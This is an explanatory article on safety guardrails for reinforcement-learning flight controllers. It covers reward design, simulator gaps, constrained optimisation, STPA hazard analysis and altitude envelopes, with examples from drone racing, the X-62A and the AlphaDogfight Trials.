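# Human-in-the-loop guardrails for reinforcement-learning controllers that may discover unsafe manoeuvres

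## Learning controllers, safe envelopes and where people can intervene

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. On an aircraft, it uses speed, attitude and position to set the throttle and control surfaces. Engineers usually write the rule for choosing commands by hand, but in a learning controller the rule comes from reinforcement learning. A program issues commands in a simulator, a formula scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the program towards commands that score well. Researchers have used such controllers to fly racing drones and small aeroplanes, and the US Air Force lets machine-learning software fly a modified fighter jet.

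Because the controller learns its rule through training, nobody decides in advance which manoeuvres it will produce. Some are useful, some are odd but harmless, and some break limits that the designers took for granted. An operator (the person or organisation that decides what the controller may do) uses human-in-the-loop guardrails to keep the controller from using dangerous manoeuvres. These guardrails include written limits, automatic filters on commands, tests before release and a pilot who can take over.

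### The reinforcement-learning loop

Swift is a small quadcopter that races through a course of seven gates. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues reported in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) that it won most of its races against each of three human champions. Its control loop is short enough to follow in full.

At each time step, the drone's sensors and a map of the track provide an observation, a list of 31 numbers. Fifteen describe the drone's position, velocity and attitude, 12 describe the corners of the next gate, and the last four are the previous command. The policy, which in Swift is a small neural network, maps this list to a new command of four numbers: the total thrust and the desired rates of rotation about three axes. A conventional low-level controller converts the command into motor speeds. The drone moves, and the loop repeats with a new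 observation.

During training a simulator stands in for the drone, and each command earns a reward, a single number with four parts:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{prog}} + r_t^{\text{perc}} + r_t^{\text{cmd}} - r_t^{\text{crash}}$$

The progress term rewards distance gained towards the next gate since the last step. The perception term rewards keeping the camera pointed at that gate, and the command term rewards smooth control. Crashing into a gate or leaving the permitted space subtracts 5 points and ends the episode, an attempt of up to 1,500 steps.

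Kaufmann and colleagues ran 100 simulated drones in parallel. After each batch of experience, the proximal policy optimisation algorithm updated the policy network to make commands more likely if they had led to more reward than a second network predicted. This cycle repeated for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. Only the policy network goes onto the real drone. It is a frozen policy if its parameters stay fixed after the operator approves it.

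The reward formula contains no instruction on how to fly a corner. The designers chose what to pay for, and training supplied the flying.

### Why a designer cannot read the behaviour off the network

Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, tackled one task both by hand and by learning, allowing a direct comparison. Their aircraft is a fixed-wing drone weighing just under three kilograms that uses a nose camera to chase other drones.

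The hand-designed version, which flew only in simulation, used layers of feedback loops. One loop controls roll rate, another controls pitch rate, and a third moves the rudder to cancel sideslip, the sideways motion of the aircraft through the air. Slower loops above these set their targets. The engineers tuned sixteen gains, the numbers that set how strongly each loop reacts, starting with the innermost loops. The pitch-rate loop still overshot its target by 26 percent, but an engineer who wants to reduce the overshoot knows roughly which gains to change and can explain the rudder's purpose in one sentence.

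The learned version, by contrast, swings the rudder from side to side so hard that the aircraft visibly yaws back and forth, in simulation and in real flight, and the researchers could not establish why. They first suspected that the motion helped the policy judge distance, but the oscillation was unchanged with a perfect simulated camera. They then considered that it might act as an air brake, but airspeed was about the same with and without it. When they fed the policy false distances, the swing grew almost in proportion to the perceived range, which shows when the behaviour occurs but not what it is for. Replacing the learned rudder commands with the conventional sideslip loop hardly lowered the success rate. The researchers wrote of the network that "its behavior can be a black box to an extent".

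Inspecting the weights would probably not have settled the matter. Swift's network has two layers of 128 nodes, with roughly 21,000 adjustable weights, and none of them has a function that an engineer could name, as each of the sixteen gains does. More fundamentally, the weights determine only the command that follows a given observation. A manoeuvre is a long series of commands, each dependent on how the machine and the air responded to the one before, so somebody has to run the controller to find out what it does.

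Such concerns predate current methods. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes flight tests, conducted between 2006 and 2008, of a neural network that kept adapting in flight. The tests exposed several difficulties, including unpredictable control behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions. In 2009 NASA began a follow-up project that put more emphasis on intuitive designs and thorough verification. Those networks were not trained with reinforcement learning, so the episode is relevant to neural control in general. Engineers accept the opacity of neural controllers because their performance can be hard to achieve otherwise. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, no traditional method had matched Swift's lap times.

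### Unfamiliar and unsafe

The safe envelope is the set of states and commands that the operator permits. For an aircraft, it might consist of a maximum g-load, an altitude floor and ceiling, and a geofence (a boundary on the map). In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used these same limits when they tested a run-time filter on a modified F-16. The filter checks each command and corrects it if necessary.

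A manoeuvre can look strange yet stay well inside the envelope. In the hardest part of the course, a descending half-loop through two gates, Swift flew a tighter line than the human champions, which gained it time. It also turned to face the next gate later than they did. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that human pilots are used to keeping the gate in view, while Swift could rely on its motion sensors and other features of the surroundings. A judge who rejected any manoeuvre a human pilot wouldn't fly might have rejected this one, even though no limit would have justified doing so.

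Conversely, an unsafe state can look routine. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a wingman flying at exactly the minimum permitted distance from its leader. The aircraft complies with the distance limit at that instant, but it is closing so fast that no available command can prevent a collision. To exclude such states, engineers try to draw the envelope as a control-invariant set, which includes only states from which some command can always keep the machine inside.

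### The X-62A VISTA

The jet in Singletary and colleagues' tests was the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16D and the only one of its kind. Much of the public evidence on how people restrain experimental flight software comes from this aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*, it first flew in 1992 as an aircraft that could imitate the handling of others, and it got its present designation in 2021 as part of an upgrade that lets AI software fly it. The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. FlightGlobal notes that a safety pilot always flies along, and The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) adds that the test pilots aboard can disengage the software. The aircraft also has safety trips, which are automatic limits that disconnect the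 experimental controller. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that there are over 200 of them. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a simulated X-62A carries a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which commands a throttle setting, a roll rate and a load factor. Pilots know these quantities better than raw rudder movements, and engineers can compare them more directly with written limits.

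### Five gates

A gate is a point where a person, or a mechanism a person has set up, accepts or refuses something. A learning controller passes through five gates: setting limits, training, release, live operation and later updates. The person accepts or refuses something different at each gate, and the time available ranges from months to a fraction of a second.

An operator who sets the limits has to accept a description, made up of a list of hazards and the boundary of the envelope. Hobbs and colleagues produced one for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural-network wingman would join formation with a piloted aircraft, before anyone had built the system. They started with unacceptable losses and derived hazards and safety constraints from them. They then asked whether it would be dangerous to give each command in the wrong context, omit it, mistime it or hold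 it for the wrong length of time. Because no machine is moving at this stage, people can take weeks to decide, but they must judge the limits before there is any behaviour to compare them with.

Before training, a person accepts the set-up, meaning the reward, the simulator and the conditions that end an episode, and can reconsider it between runs. Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained more than 120 policies in this way, and a change to the observations usually took several hours of computing. A person cannot review each command the program tries during training, because there are too many. Swift took 100 million steps in 50 minutes, or about 33,000 per second. Where exploration has to stay safe, software must block the unsafe commands. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, explains why penalties in the reward are not enough: even a fully trained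 policy that makes the best choices it can is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. A shield, computed from a formal safety rule and a model of the surroundings, removes such actions from the policy's options or overwrites them. The operator may decide to do without a shield in a simulator, where a crash damages nothing.

At release, somebody accepts a particular frozen policy for use on a real machine, based on tests. This takes weeks or months. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an Air Force account of two test programmes that flew in April 2026, writes that the teams finished all ground testing within three months, and presents this as fast. Lockheed Martin's press release *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) gives the same three months for integration and ground tests. Loading the software takes far less time. Breaking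 Defense (2023) reported that one AI system flew the X-62A on 9 December 2022 and a completely different one flew it less than two hours later. Presumably the team had cleared both well before that day. Being able to swap policies so easily is a reason to tie an approval to one specific policy rather than to the aircraft.

Live operation again requires two decisions, whether to accept the next command and whether to continue the flight. The drone of van Hamersveld and colleagues receives a new command every 20 milliseconds. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average visual reaction time of 220 milliseconds for expert drone pilots, so about eleven commands go by before a person can respond to the first. A run-time filter therefore has to check the nominal command, the one the policy outputs, while the person decides, within seconds or sometimes less, whether the flight should continue.

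Operators again have more time to decide when a policy is later updated, although the updates themselves may arrive quickly. Kaufmann and colleagues refined Swift's policy with about 50 seconds of real flight data and 20 million further simulated steps, which would take some ten minutes at the earlier rate. They then refined it once more, and had to compare the two versions to learn that the differences in behaviour were negligible. Van Hamersveld and colleagues discovered after their flights that an error in the training simulator had made turning about twice as hard as in reality. They still kept the old policy, because a new one would not have been comparable with the flights already on record. An operator can usually wait like this because the old policy remains available, but waiting carries its own risk when the update repairs a dangerous fault.

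### Approving an action and supervising with a power to stop

A person can either approve a controller's actions before they happen or supervise the controller as it acts on its own, with the power to stop it. Strictly, "human in the loop" describes only approval, though people often use it for both. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, uses "human-on-the-loop" for its newer tests with modified F-16s, in which pilots sit in the cockpit, monitor the software and use a switch to move between human and AI control.

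If the person is distracted or late, a system that needs approval leaves the machine as it was, whereas one that relies on intervention lets the manoeuvre go ahead. Approval would therefore be better everywhere if people were fast enough to give it. They are fast enough when they set limits, release a policy or review an update, and in flight they can still approve large steps such as the start of a task.

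The interception flights of van Hamersveld and colleagues combined the two. The operators pointed the aircraft at its target by hand and switched the controller on once the camera feed confirmed a detection. The pilot's stick then had no effect until somebody switched the controller off. On the first of six attempts against a real target, the detector picked up a bird or another aircraft, and the operators mistook it for the target and approved the chase. Supervision worked better. In all three successful interceptions, the pilots took back control and steered the two aircraft apart. But they knew that the danger would come at the end of the chase, whereas a supervisor watching for a manoeuvre that nobody has seen before does not know when to expect it.

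## How a learning controller comes to adopt an unsafe manoeuvre

Reinforcement learning favours behaviour that scores well in the simulator, and a dangerous manoeuvre can score well if the designers left a limit out of the reward or set the penalty for breaking it too low. It can also score well if the simulator models its effects incorrectly. A policy that behaves safely throughout training can still become dangerous when the machine meets conditions that training did not include. These causes need different remedies, since raising a penalty, for example, does not prevent a crash that the simulator cannot produce.

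### A limit missing from the reward

On 20 August 2020, a learning controller beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, partly by flying straight at him and firing. The match ended the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran for DARPA. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how eight teams spent most of a year building software pilots, which fought the laboratory's own software and then each other. Heron Systems, a small company, trained the winner on billions of simulated dogfights. The human pilot, call sign Banger, had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course and flew with a virtual-reality headset and replica controls.

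Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, set out the scoring. Nobody fired a simulated bullet. An aircraft did damage for as long as its opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide, extending from its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. With the distance $x$ in feet, the damage per second was

$$D(x) = \frac{3000 - x}{2500}$$

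The damage rate rose from zero at 3,000 feet to one at 500 feet, with no damage at closer range. A fight ended when one aircraft had taken enough damage or sank below the "hard deck" of 1,000 feet, which counted as a loss. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw. Pope and colleagues list no penalty for a collision.

Damage therefore built up fastest at 500 feet, whichever way the opponent was facing. Two fighters that start on equal terms first meet nose to nose, so a controller with good enough aim can first score there. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander estimates that a gun shot is possible for about three seconds in such a pass. Heron's controller repeatedly lined up a shot in that time. The commander counted 15 valid gun attacks by the controller over the five fights and none by the pilot.

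The same pass would break the rules on a training flight. The commander explains that the Navy prohibits gun shots from the front because two aircraft pointing at each other may well collide. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final, describes similar Air Force limits. No aircraft may enter a 500-foot "bubble" around another, and gun shots are banned from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which rules out the 45 degrees on either side of its nose. Both limits appear in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), which also sets a minimum altitude of 5,000 feet for unrestricted manoeuvring. The contest organisers left out the bubble and the angle limit, and set the floor at 1,000 feet.

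Banger thought this had put him at a disadvantage. He told Aviation Week that years of training under the rules build habits, and that he was uncomfortable steering into a position where he might hit something. The controller's training had produced no such habits. His account is plausible but incomplete. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the DARPA programme, said both aircraft had routinely broken the two limits, so Banger had set aside at least some of his caution.

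The safe envelope for the head-on pass depends on the setting. The pass was skilful by the contest's scoring, since it did damage before the opponent could reply. On a training flight it would be a violation, because the purpose is practice and a collision could kill two people. In *Air Combat Maneuvering*, a US Navy training text, the 500-foot bubble is a rule for training, and pilots fighting a real enemy must take the enemy's weapons into account. Banger said that in combat he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot.

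Lockheed Martin's team, which came second, published its reward formulas, and they show how an omission turns into a manoeuvre. The team trained three separate policies and a fourth network, the selector, that switched between them. One policy, called Control Zone, earned reward for getting behind the opponent and pointing at it from there. The other two, the "shooters", had a simpler reward:

$$r = r^{\text{point}} + r^{\text{hit}} + r^{\text{exposed}} + r^{\text{deck}}$$

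The first term penalises pointing away from the opponent, the second rewards holding the opponent in the gun cone, the third penalises being in the opponent's cone, and the fourth penalises flying too low. No term depends on the direction of approach, and Pope and colleagues report that the shooters therefore learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. Lockheed's controller also beat the weapons-course graduate 5–0, with shots from the front and the side. Two teams with different methods arrived at much the same unsafe pass, which suggests that it came from the scoring rather than from a quirk of Heron's training.

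Control Zone did penalise coming too close, but only behind the opponent, to stop the aircraft from overshooting. A reader skimming the list of terms might mistake the penalty for protection against collisions.

DeMay and colleagues warn of a related problem with reward shaping, which adds frequent small rewards for behaviour that experts consider good. Designers use it because the true score arrives too rarely to learn from, but the added rewards often encourage unintended behaviour. The laboratory preferred to train its own controllers on easy versions of the task and gradually increase the difficulty. This avoids badly chosen extra rewards, but it could not have supplied a collision rule that the contest lacked.

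### A penalty too small to deter

Suppose the designers do remember the crash and put a price on it. A manoeuvre gains 10 points and has a 1 percent chance of ending in a crash that costs 500. On average it earns

$$10 - 0.01 \times 500 = +5$$

Suppose a manoeuvre gains 10 units of reward per attempt but causes a crash once in 100 attempts, and each crash carries a penalty of $K$. The average reward is then $10 - 0.01K$. If the alternative earns nothing, training will adopt the manoeuvre when $K$ is below 1,000. To prevent this, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the probability of a crash. With the same gain and a crash once in 10,000 attempts, it must exceed 100,000.

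The designers have to set the crash penalty before training, when they don't know which manoeuvres the controller will find or how likely each is to cause a crash. A very large penalty makes the controller give up useful manoeuvres too. With a penalty of 100,000 points, a manoeuvre that gains 10 points and crashes once in 5,000 attempts averages −10 points per attempt, so the controller learns to avoid it, although the operator of a simulator-trained racing drone might gladly accept that risk. Even a large penalty also has no effect until a crash occurs. If the probability of a crash is one in 10,000, there is a 61 percent chance that 5,000 attempts will include none, and the controller then learns as if the manoeuvre carried no risk.

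Delay weakens a penalty further. Most algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor slightly below one for each step until it arrives. Pope and colleagues used 0.99, and their three flying policies issued 50 commands a second. A crash five seconds away is 250 steps away, so its penalty shrinks to $0.99^{250}$, or about 8 percent, of its nominal size. If the 10 points in the example arrive immediately and the crash comes five seconds later, the penalty has to exceed roughly 12,300 instead of 1,000. This is a problem for aircraft because a crash can become unavoidable several seconds before impact.

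The hard deck in the AlphaDogfight Trials is the nearest documented case, though it does not prove the point. Lockheed's penalty for flying low grew from almost nothing at 1,400 feet to almost four points per step at 1,200 feet. The selector in the version Lockheed entered earned up to five points for each step with the opponent in the gun cone, so in principle it could earn a net reward by shooting at 1,100 feet, just above the altitude at which it would lose. In 300 test fights, however, this version never lost by sinking through the deck. An earlier version with the same altitude penalty did so seven times, and one whose selector had no altitude penalty did so three times. These counts are too small to show how much the penalty contributed.

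Heron had a more serious problem. Benjamin Bell, the lead developer, told Aviation Week that in earlier trials the company's controllers had gone through the deck almost 50 percent of the time when defending. Heron aimed for no deck violations in the final and had none against Banger, even when he flew low in the last fight to provoke one. Bell did not say whether a larger penalty had caused the improvement.

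### A simulator error that the policy exploits

The reward and its penalties depend on what happens in the simulator. The simulation gap, which is the difference between the simulator and the real machine, is a separate cause of unsafe behaviour when it makes a manoeuvre look better than it is.

Simulator errors that make a manoeuvre look worse than it is are less dangerous. Van Hamersveld and colleagues found that their simulator made turning too difficult, an error that did not lead training to favour sharp turns. But training compares huge numbers of manoeuvres and keeps the highest scorers, which are more likely to include those the simulator overrates. A simulator can therefore be accurate on average and still be wrong about the manoeuvres the policy learns to use.

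In the worked example, a simulator that never models the crash makes its probability zero:

$$10 - 0 \times K = 10$$

No value of $K$ changes the result, but a penalty can help if it applies to something that the simulator does model and that happens before the crash. The AlphaDogfight software calculated the distance between the aircraft at every step, so a designer could have discouraged collisions by penalising any approach closer than 500 feet, without simulating impacts. This works only for hazards that someone has thought of.

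The contest also shows how a policy can benefit from a simplification in its simulator. In a real gun attack, the pilot must judge the target's plane of motion, its range and how far ahead of it to aim, all at once, and the Navy commander considers a head-on shot unlikely to hit. In the simulator, pointing the nose was enough, which made the head-on shot reliable. Bell told Aviation Week that this simplification spared the team from teaching the controller when to fire, for which training data were very sparse.

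The controller also knew the exact position and motion of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. Justin Mock, who commentated for DARPA, spoke of "superhuman aiming ability" in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020), but he limited his praise to this specific scenario. In Aviation Today (2020), he noted that nobody has such perfect information in actual combat. The simulator also left out the strain on a human body. In the last fight both aircraft turned at 9 g for a prolonged period, whereas the Navy commander recalls holding 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge and then going home to rest. Ignoring that strain matters little in an uncrewed aircraft, but it would endanger the safety pilot in the X-62A.

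The organisers knew about these simplifications, which are better described as deliberate shortcuts than as mistakes, and DeMay and colleagues acknowledge the perfect information in their conclusions. An unknown error of the same kind would affect training in the same way, but it would be harder to find because the only sign of it in the simulator would be a good score.

### Real conditions unlike those of training

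Even an accurate simulator covers only the situations someone builds into it. A neural network returns a command for any observation it receives, including observations far from its training data, for which the reward never shaped its commands. The adaptive flight controllers of 2006 to 2008 had similar trouble in unexpected conditions.

Tiny differences in a controller's commands can change the outcome of a flight. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced commands that differed by around one part in a million on different models of graphics processor. They suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently. Each command changes the next observation, so at 50 commands a second the differences accumulated until the flight paths separated, sometimes by enough to turn a win into a loss. To fix this, the team retrained all the policies on rounded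 numbers, with six decimals for observations and two for commands. The aircraft and the opponent were both simulated, so the divergence occurred without the wind, wear or sensor faults that a real flight would add.

Another part of the controller can create the unfamiliar conditions. Each of Lockheed's three flying policies had separately learned to stay above the deck. The team still gave the selector its own altitude penalty, because the selector might otherwise learn sequences of switches that took the aircraft too low. One policy could hand over control in a dive that the next would never have entered. An operator who had tested and approved each policy separately would have missed this risk.

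Finally, opponents may look for such conditions on purpose. The rules prohibited the controllers from learning during the contest, but Banger could change his tactics between fights. In the fifth he did, surviving the first passes by manoeuvring hard and then going low. Heron had prepared for that. If it had not, the same trick would presumably have worked every time, because the controller's policy was frozen and could not adapt.

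Designers can train the controller under a wider range of conditions. Pope and colleagues planned to add imperfect information and domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's properties from one episode to the next so that the policy cannot depend on any single version. This helps against variations that the designers think to include.

### Limits on expected cost

The trouble with penalties is that they trade safety against performance at a price fixed in advance. Researchers often separate the two with a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version, which Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, trace to work by Altman in 1999, adds a cost $c$ for unsafe events and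 a limit $d$ on its total. For a policy $\pi$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, the expected reward and the expected cost are

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

and the task is to find

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

The usual method of solving it turns the limit back into a price, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

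$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

During training, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit. The designers specify how much cost they will tolerate instead of guessing a penalty, and the algorithm searches for the value of $\lambda$ that meets that limit.

In the earlier example, this method makes the dangerous manoeuvre less frequent but does not eliminate it. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, there is no discounting, and the limit is 0.005, or one crash in 200 flights. The manoeuvre causes one crash in 100 flights, so a policy that always uses it exceeds the limit. The best permitted policy uses it on half of its flights, chosen at random, which meets the limit exactly and earns 5 points on average. The multiplier settles at 1,000, the break-even penalty from before.

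An average can also hide how bad a single violation is. Suppose the cost is the number of metres by which an aircraft drops below its altitude floor, and the limit is an average of one metre per flight. A policy that always flies one metre too low meets this limit, but so does one that stays above the floor on 99 flights and drops 100 metres below it on the hundredth, when the aircraft may well hit the ground.

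### Stricter constraints

A chance constraint limits the probability of any violation during a flight, however small or large:

$$\Pr_\pi(\text{the machine leaves the safe envelope at some time}) \le \delta$$

With $\delta$ set at 0.5 percent, both low-flying policies fail because the first breaks the floor on every flight and the second does so on 1 percent of flights. Good behaviour on other flights no longer makes up for a deep drop. But the constraint still permits violations on a fraction $\delta$ of flights, and the policy that uses the risky manoeuvre half the time passes as before.

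An almost-sure constraint removes this allowance by requiring the machine to stay inside the envelope at all times with probability one. There may be no policy that can satisfy it. If gusts of any strength are possible, however rare, a strong enough gust will push any aircraft out of its envelope. Engineers therefore usually assume a maximum disturbance and require safety against all disturbances up to that size. The guarantee holds only if no disturbance exceeds the assumed maximum.

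Rao and colleagues build such a requirement into learning itself. They give every state a safety margin, which is negative if the state is a failure, and judge a course of action by the lowest margin it leads to under the worst disturbance in their model. A course with margins of 300, 200, −50 and 400 metres is unsafe because one of them is negative, even though the margins add up to 850. The method then caps the value of a course of action according to its safety, so no amount of reward can compensate for a predicted failure.

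The researchers prove that, once learning has converged, the policy earns as much reward as it can while staying safe at all times. Their convergence analysis covers problems with a finite number of states and actions. In tests on continuous control tasks, where neural networks approximated the values, they report near-zero violations. That is a good result for a learned policy, but it falls short of the almost-sure guarantee that some operators need.

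A stricter constraint also protects only against failures that somebody has defined. If Heron had trained its controller to respect every AlphaDogfight rule with probability one, the controller could still have flown head-on at Banger, because none of those rules forbade it.

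## How operators write the safe envelope down

To define failures before training starts, an operator needs a systematic way to list them. One method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical guidance on using it, and *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides it into four steps. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, diagram who controls what, look for commands that could cause a hazard, and work out how each command could come about.

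### From an accident to a requirement

Hobbs and colleagues applied the method to a learning controller in their analysis of Have Leash, a hypothetical flight test. A human pilot flies the lead aircraft through planned manoeuvres. The wingman is the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet, and its policy must fly it into formation from a distance and hold it there. A run-time filter checks each of the policy's commands and corrects any that would cause a collision or take the aircraft out of the test area. A selector then passes on either the filtered command or the safety pilot's.

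The analysts started with five types of accident: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the purpose of the flight. From these they derived six hazards, including flying too close to another aircraft, losing control, and manoeuvring too violently for the pilot or the airframe. Negating each hazard gives a safety constraint. For example, "aircraft violates minimum separation" becomes "the aircraft shall keep minimum separation".

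This constraint covers manoeuvres nobody has imagined, because it concerns the distance between aircraft, not how they are flown. It would have ruled out the head-on gun attack in the AlphaDogfight Trials even if nobody had foreseen it. But engineers can't work out from it what to build, so the analysts went through the signals between components and considered four ways each could be unsafe.

| How the signal is unsafe | Example in Have Leash | Resulting requirement |
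|---|---|---|
| Somebody or something gives it when it is wrong | The filter sends a speed in feet per second to a selector that expects knots | The filter uses the selector's units and format |
| It is missing when needed | A data dropout keeps the filter's correction from reaching the selector | The selector alerts the pilot when no signal arrives |
| It comes too early or too late | The filter takes too long to calculate a correction | The filter finishes within part of its time slot |
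| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The lead pilot talks on the radio for longer than necessary and distracts both crews | Crews learn the radio procedure before take-off |

The late correction can be traced from the accidents it could cause to a requirement on the filter. The accidents are a death and the loss of an aircraft, and the hazard that leads to both is insufficient separation. The constraint is to keep the minimum separation, and the unsafe control action is a correction that arrives too late to do so. In one scenario, the filter's calculation overruns its time slot. Hobbs and colleagues' requirement RL2.W2.12 is that the filter must compute a solution within a portion of that slot.

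The requirement doesn't say what portion of each time slot the filter may use, so an engineer can test it only once someone sets that figure. Suppose the filter runs 50 times a second, which makes each slot 20 milliseconds long, and the team allows the filter half of each slot. Engineers can then run the filter on the flight computer with many inputs and reject any version that takes longer than 10 milliseconds. If the aircraft are closing at 100 metres per second, they get two metres closer with every missed slot. An engineer who started from "do not collide" might well have overlooked the computing time.

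The same method also produces requirements for training. In a scenario that Hobbs and colleagues give, the policy may issue a command that would bring the aircraft too close together because its training ignored the safety constraints. They therefore require that training penalise violations, use a filter, or both. They describe the requirements as early-stage work, and other analysts might have written a different list.

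### Hard limits and preferences

A hard limit is one that the machine must not break. Minimum separation in Have Leash is a hard limit, and the filter checks it as a formula. If $p_W$ and $p_L$ are the positions of the wingman and the lead in three dimensions, the bars stand for the straight-line distance between them, and $\rho$ is the minimum distance, the requirement is

$$\lVert p_W-p_L\rVert-\rho \;\ge\; 0$$

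Hobbs and colleagues found that they also needed "soft" constraints, which describe desirable behaviour that nothing strictly enforces. Designers reward the policy for respecting them in training, and the safety pilot watches for violations in flight. There are four:

- Within 500 feet of the lead, the wingman should stay behind it, with its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail.
- Within 500 feet, it should fly no higher than the lead, so that the safety pilot can see the other aircraft.
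- Between 100 and 300 feet, it should avoid abrupt movements towards the lead and close at a steady rate below 10 feet per second.
- It should stay 50 feet away from the path that the lead has flown in the past 60 seconds, where the air is turbulent with jet wash.

These constraints are soft because the danger often depends on how long the violation lasts. Some aircraft can cross jet wash quickly without trouble, but staying in it wears out the aircraft and can lead to a loss of control. A hard limit would forbid the harmless crossing too.

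The drawback is that a policy can violate a soft constraint to gain reward, just as it can with any penalty. The filter doesn't prevent this because it doesn't account for jet wash, and its own correction could steer the wingman into jet wash while avoiding a collision. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require that the safety pilot be told about this gap, and they leave the pilot to decide when to intervene. This is a demanding task, since loss of control is one of the six hazards and the pilot cannot see the turbulent air.

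### Why being inside the limit is not enough

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no limit at that moment. The safe set contains only states from which the machine will continue to respect the limits. The paper gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not yet hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because stopping in two feet would require braking at about 167 times the acceleration of gravity.

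Two definitions make this exact. Let $x(t)$ be the state of the machine at time $t$. A set $S$ is forward invariant under a particular controller if a machine that starts in $S$ never leaves:

$$x(0)\in S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t)\in S \quad \text{for all } t\ge 0$$

A set is control-invariant if at least one controller can make it forward invariant using only commands that the machine can carry out. A learned policy may still take the machine out of a control-invariant set, because forward invariance depends on which controller is in use.

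### The altitude floor

An altitude floor is the simplest useful case. Singletary and colleagues write it as $h = H - H_{\min}$, the aircraft's altitude minus the floor, which must not be negative. This formula does not include the descent rate, so an aircraft one metre above the floor meets the condition whether it is flying level or diving.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at $v = 60$ m/s and can accelerate upwards at $a = 15$ m/s². The height it loses before it stops descending is

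$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{60^2}{2\times 15}=120\ \text{m}$$

If half a second passes before the aircraft responds, it loses another $60\times0.5=30$ m, for a total of 150 m. For a delay $\tau$, the envelope for a descending aircraft becomes

$$H - H_{\min} - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2a}\;\ge\;0$$

With a floor of 1,000 m, an aircraft at 1,140 m passes the original test by 140 m. It also passes a test that allows for the 120 m lost in the pull-up but not the 30 m lost during the delay. If it then pulls up, it bottoms out at 990 m, 10 m below the floor.

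Without the delay, this envelope is control-invariant. If an aircraft exactly on the boundary pulls up as hard as it can, its altitude and the height it needs to stop, $v^2/2a$, both fall at a rate of $v$. The margin therefore stays at zero until the descent ends exactly at the floor. With a delay, the calculation has to include commands already sent but not yet in effect. If the aircraft is still accelerating downwards at 5 m/s² during the half second, it needs about 161 m instead of 150 m.

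The height needed grows with the square of the descent rate. At 120 m/s, the same aircraft needs 540 m, including the delay. The height also depends on the other limits. In some of their X-62A flights, Singletary and colleagues combined an altitude floor with a limit of 4 g. In a shallow dive with level wings, supporting the aircraft's weight leaves about 3 g, enough to stop a 60 m/s descent in roughly 61 m. If the aircraft stays banked at 60 degrees, only half the lift points upwards, and it needs about 183 m. Lowering the limit to 2 g is easier on the pilot, but it also triples the height needed with level wings to about 183 m, so an operator cannot set each limit separately.

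The envelope therefore has to include bank angle and anything else that affects the pull-up. Singletary and colleagues used a simplified aircraft model with eight variables. An engineer who tried 100 values of each would have to check $100^8$, or ten million billion, combinations. So engineers often settle for a smaller control-invariant set that they can compute, rather than the largest possible one.

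Even a correct formula depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. In the flight tests, the commands always stayed within the g-limit, but the measured load exceeded it by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model's. A margin on the command would have prevented this, but it would also have ruled out some permitted manoeuvres.

### Courtesy, predictability and exceptions

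Some of what a good wingman does has no obvious formula. Hobbs and colleagues recorded two concerns from interviews for the Have Leash analysis as possible causes of hazards: the wingman might manoeuvre in a way the lead pilot does not expect, or it might force the lead to change course. Either could happen while the aircraft stayed a legal distance apart.

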